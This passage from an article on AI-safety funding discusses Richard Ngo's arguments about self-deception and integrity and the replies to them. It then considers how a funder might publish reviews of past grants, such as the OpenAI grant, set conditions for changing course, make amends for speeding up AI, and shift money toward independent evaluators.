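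Ngo also proposed treating appeals to very uncertain counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the speaker has shown a lot of integrity. A critic thought this would demand too much conformity and exclude many good plans. Someone else shared Ngo's worry about self-deception but concluded that if people can't trust their own judgement, they should rely more on standard methods that others can check, such as ordinary economics, and less on ideas about virtue and integrity.

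Other replies discussed what people give up by showing restraint. Jan Kulveit, the ACS member who complained that restraint earns almost no credit, added that the people best known in the field for their integrity often began by taking a step towards power. Daniel Kokotajlo became influential by joining OpenAI, leaving it on principle and warning the public. A wiser person who never joined might have gone unnoticed. Ngo's own audience and savings come partly from his years at OpenAI, and he agreed that this should make people more sceptical of his advice.

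Kulveit would rather change people's incentives than ask them to keep making such sacrifices. Ngo answered that he is mainly trying to persuade the few people who can make them, because a small group with high standards can grow quickly. That may be true of researchers, but it is less useful to a funder, which has to work with many ordinary people.

### What a funder should do about it

The easiest first step is to publish reviews, such as the missing three-year review of the OpenAI grant. A useful review would set out what the staff expected, what happened, and what they think would have happened without the grant. It would also name the other funders, so that readers could avoid counting the same result twice. Confidentiality is an obstacle for board members, but a funder could publish after a delay or let an outside reviewer see the private evidence. Ngo would also want the decision-makers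 to write in their own names. He lists Holden Karnofsky among influential figures who have not written such a retrospective.

Reviews are more convincing if the funder says in advance what would change its mind. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have written that it would reconsider the remaining payments if OpenAI came to depend on investors who could overrule the board in practice. A funder of RLHF could have recorded Christiano's expectation that debate and similar methods would soon give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. When those results didn't appear, the funder would have had a reason to move money to other research. Setting conditions like these makes self-deception easier for others to notice, though it doesn't prevent it.

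Repairing the harm is more difficult. People often owe something for damage they cause innocently, as when a guest breaks a vase, but a speed-up affects everyone, and nobody can give the time back. The funder could instead try to reduce the risk by as much as it added. If it accepts responsibility for 4 weeks, and each lost year adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, it would need to remove 4/52, or about 0.08 points. Only grants beyond those it would have made anyway should count. A strict consequentialist would see no separate duty to make amends, because the funder should already be making the best grants it can. Trying to make amends could even tempt it to fund risky projects that might bring a large benefit quickly.

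The funder can also change what it pays for. A donor who gives an AI company unrestricted money has little control over what follows, even with a board seat. Grants to independent evaluators or for specific research are easier to stop, and a grantee that doesn't sell AI has less reason to turn a safety finding into a product. Marks recommends several such organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, over work that accelerates a favoured company. If a review finds that the staff repeatedly dismissed good warnings, changing the type of grant won't be enough, and donors should ask for different decision-makers.
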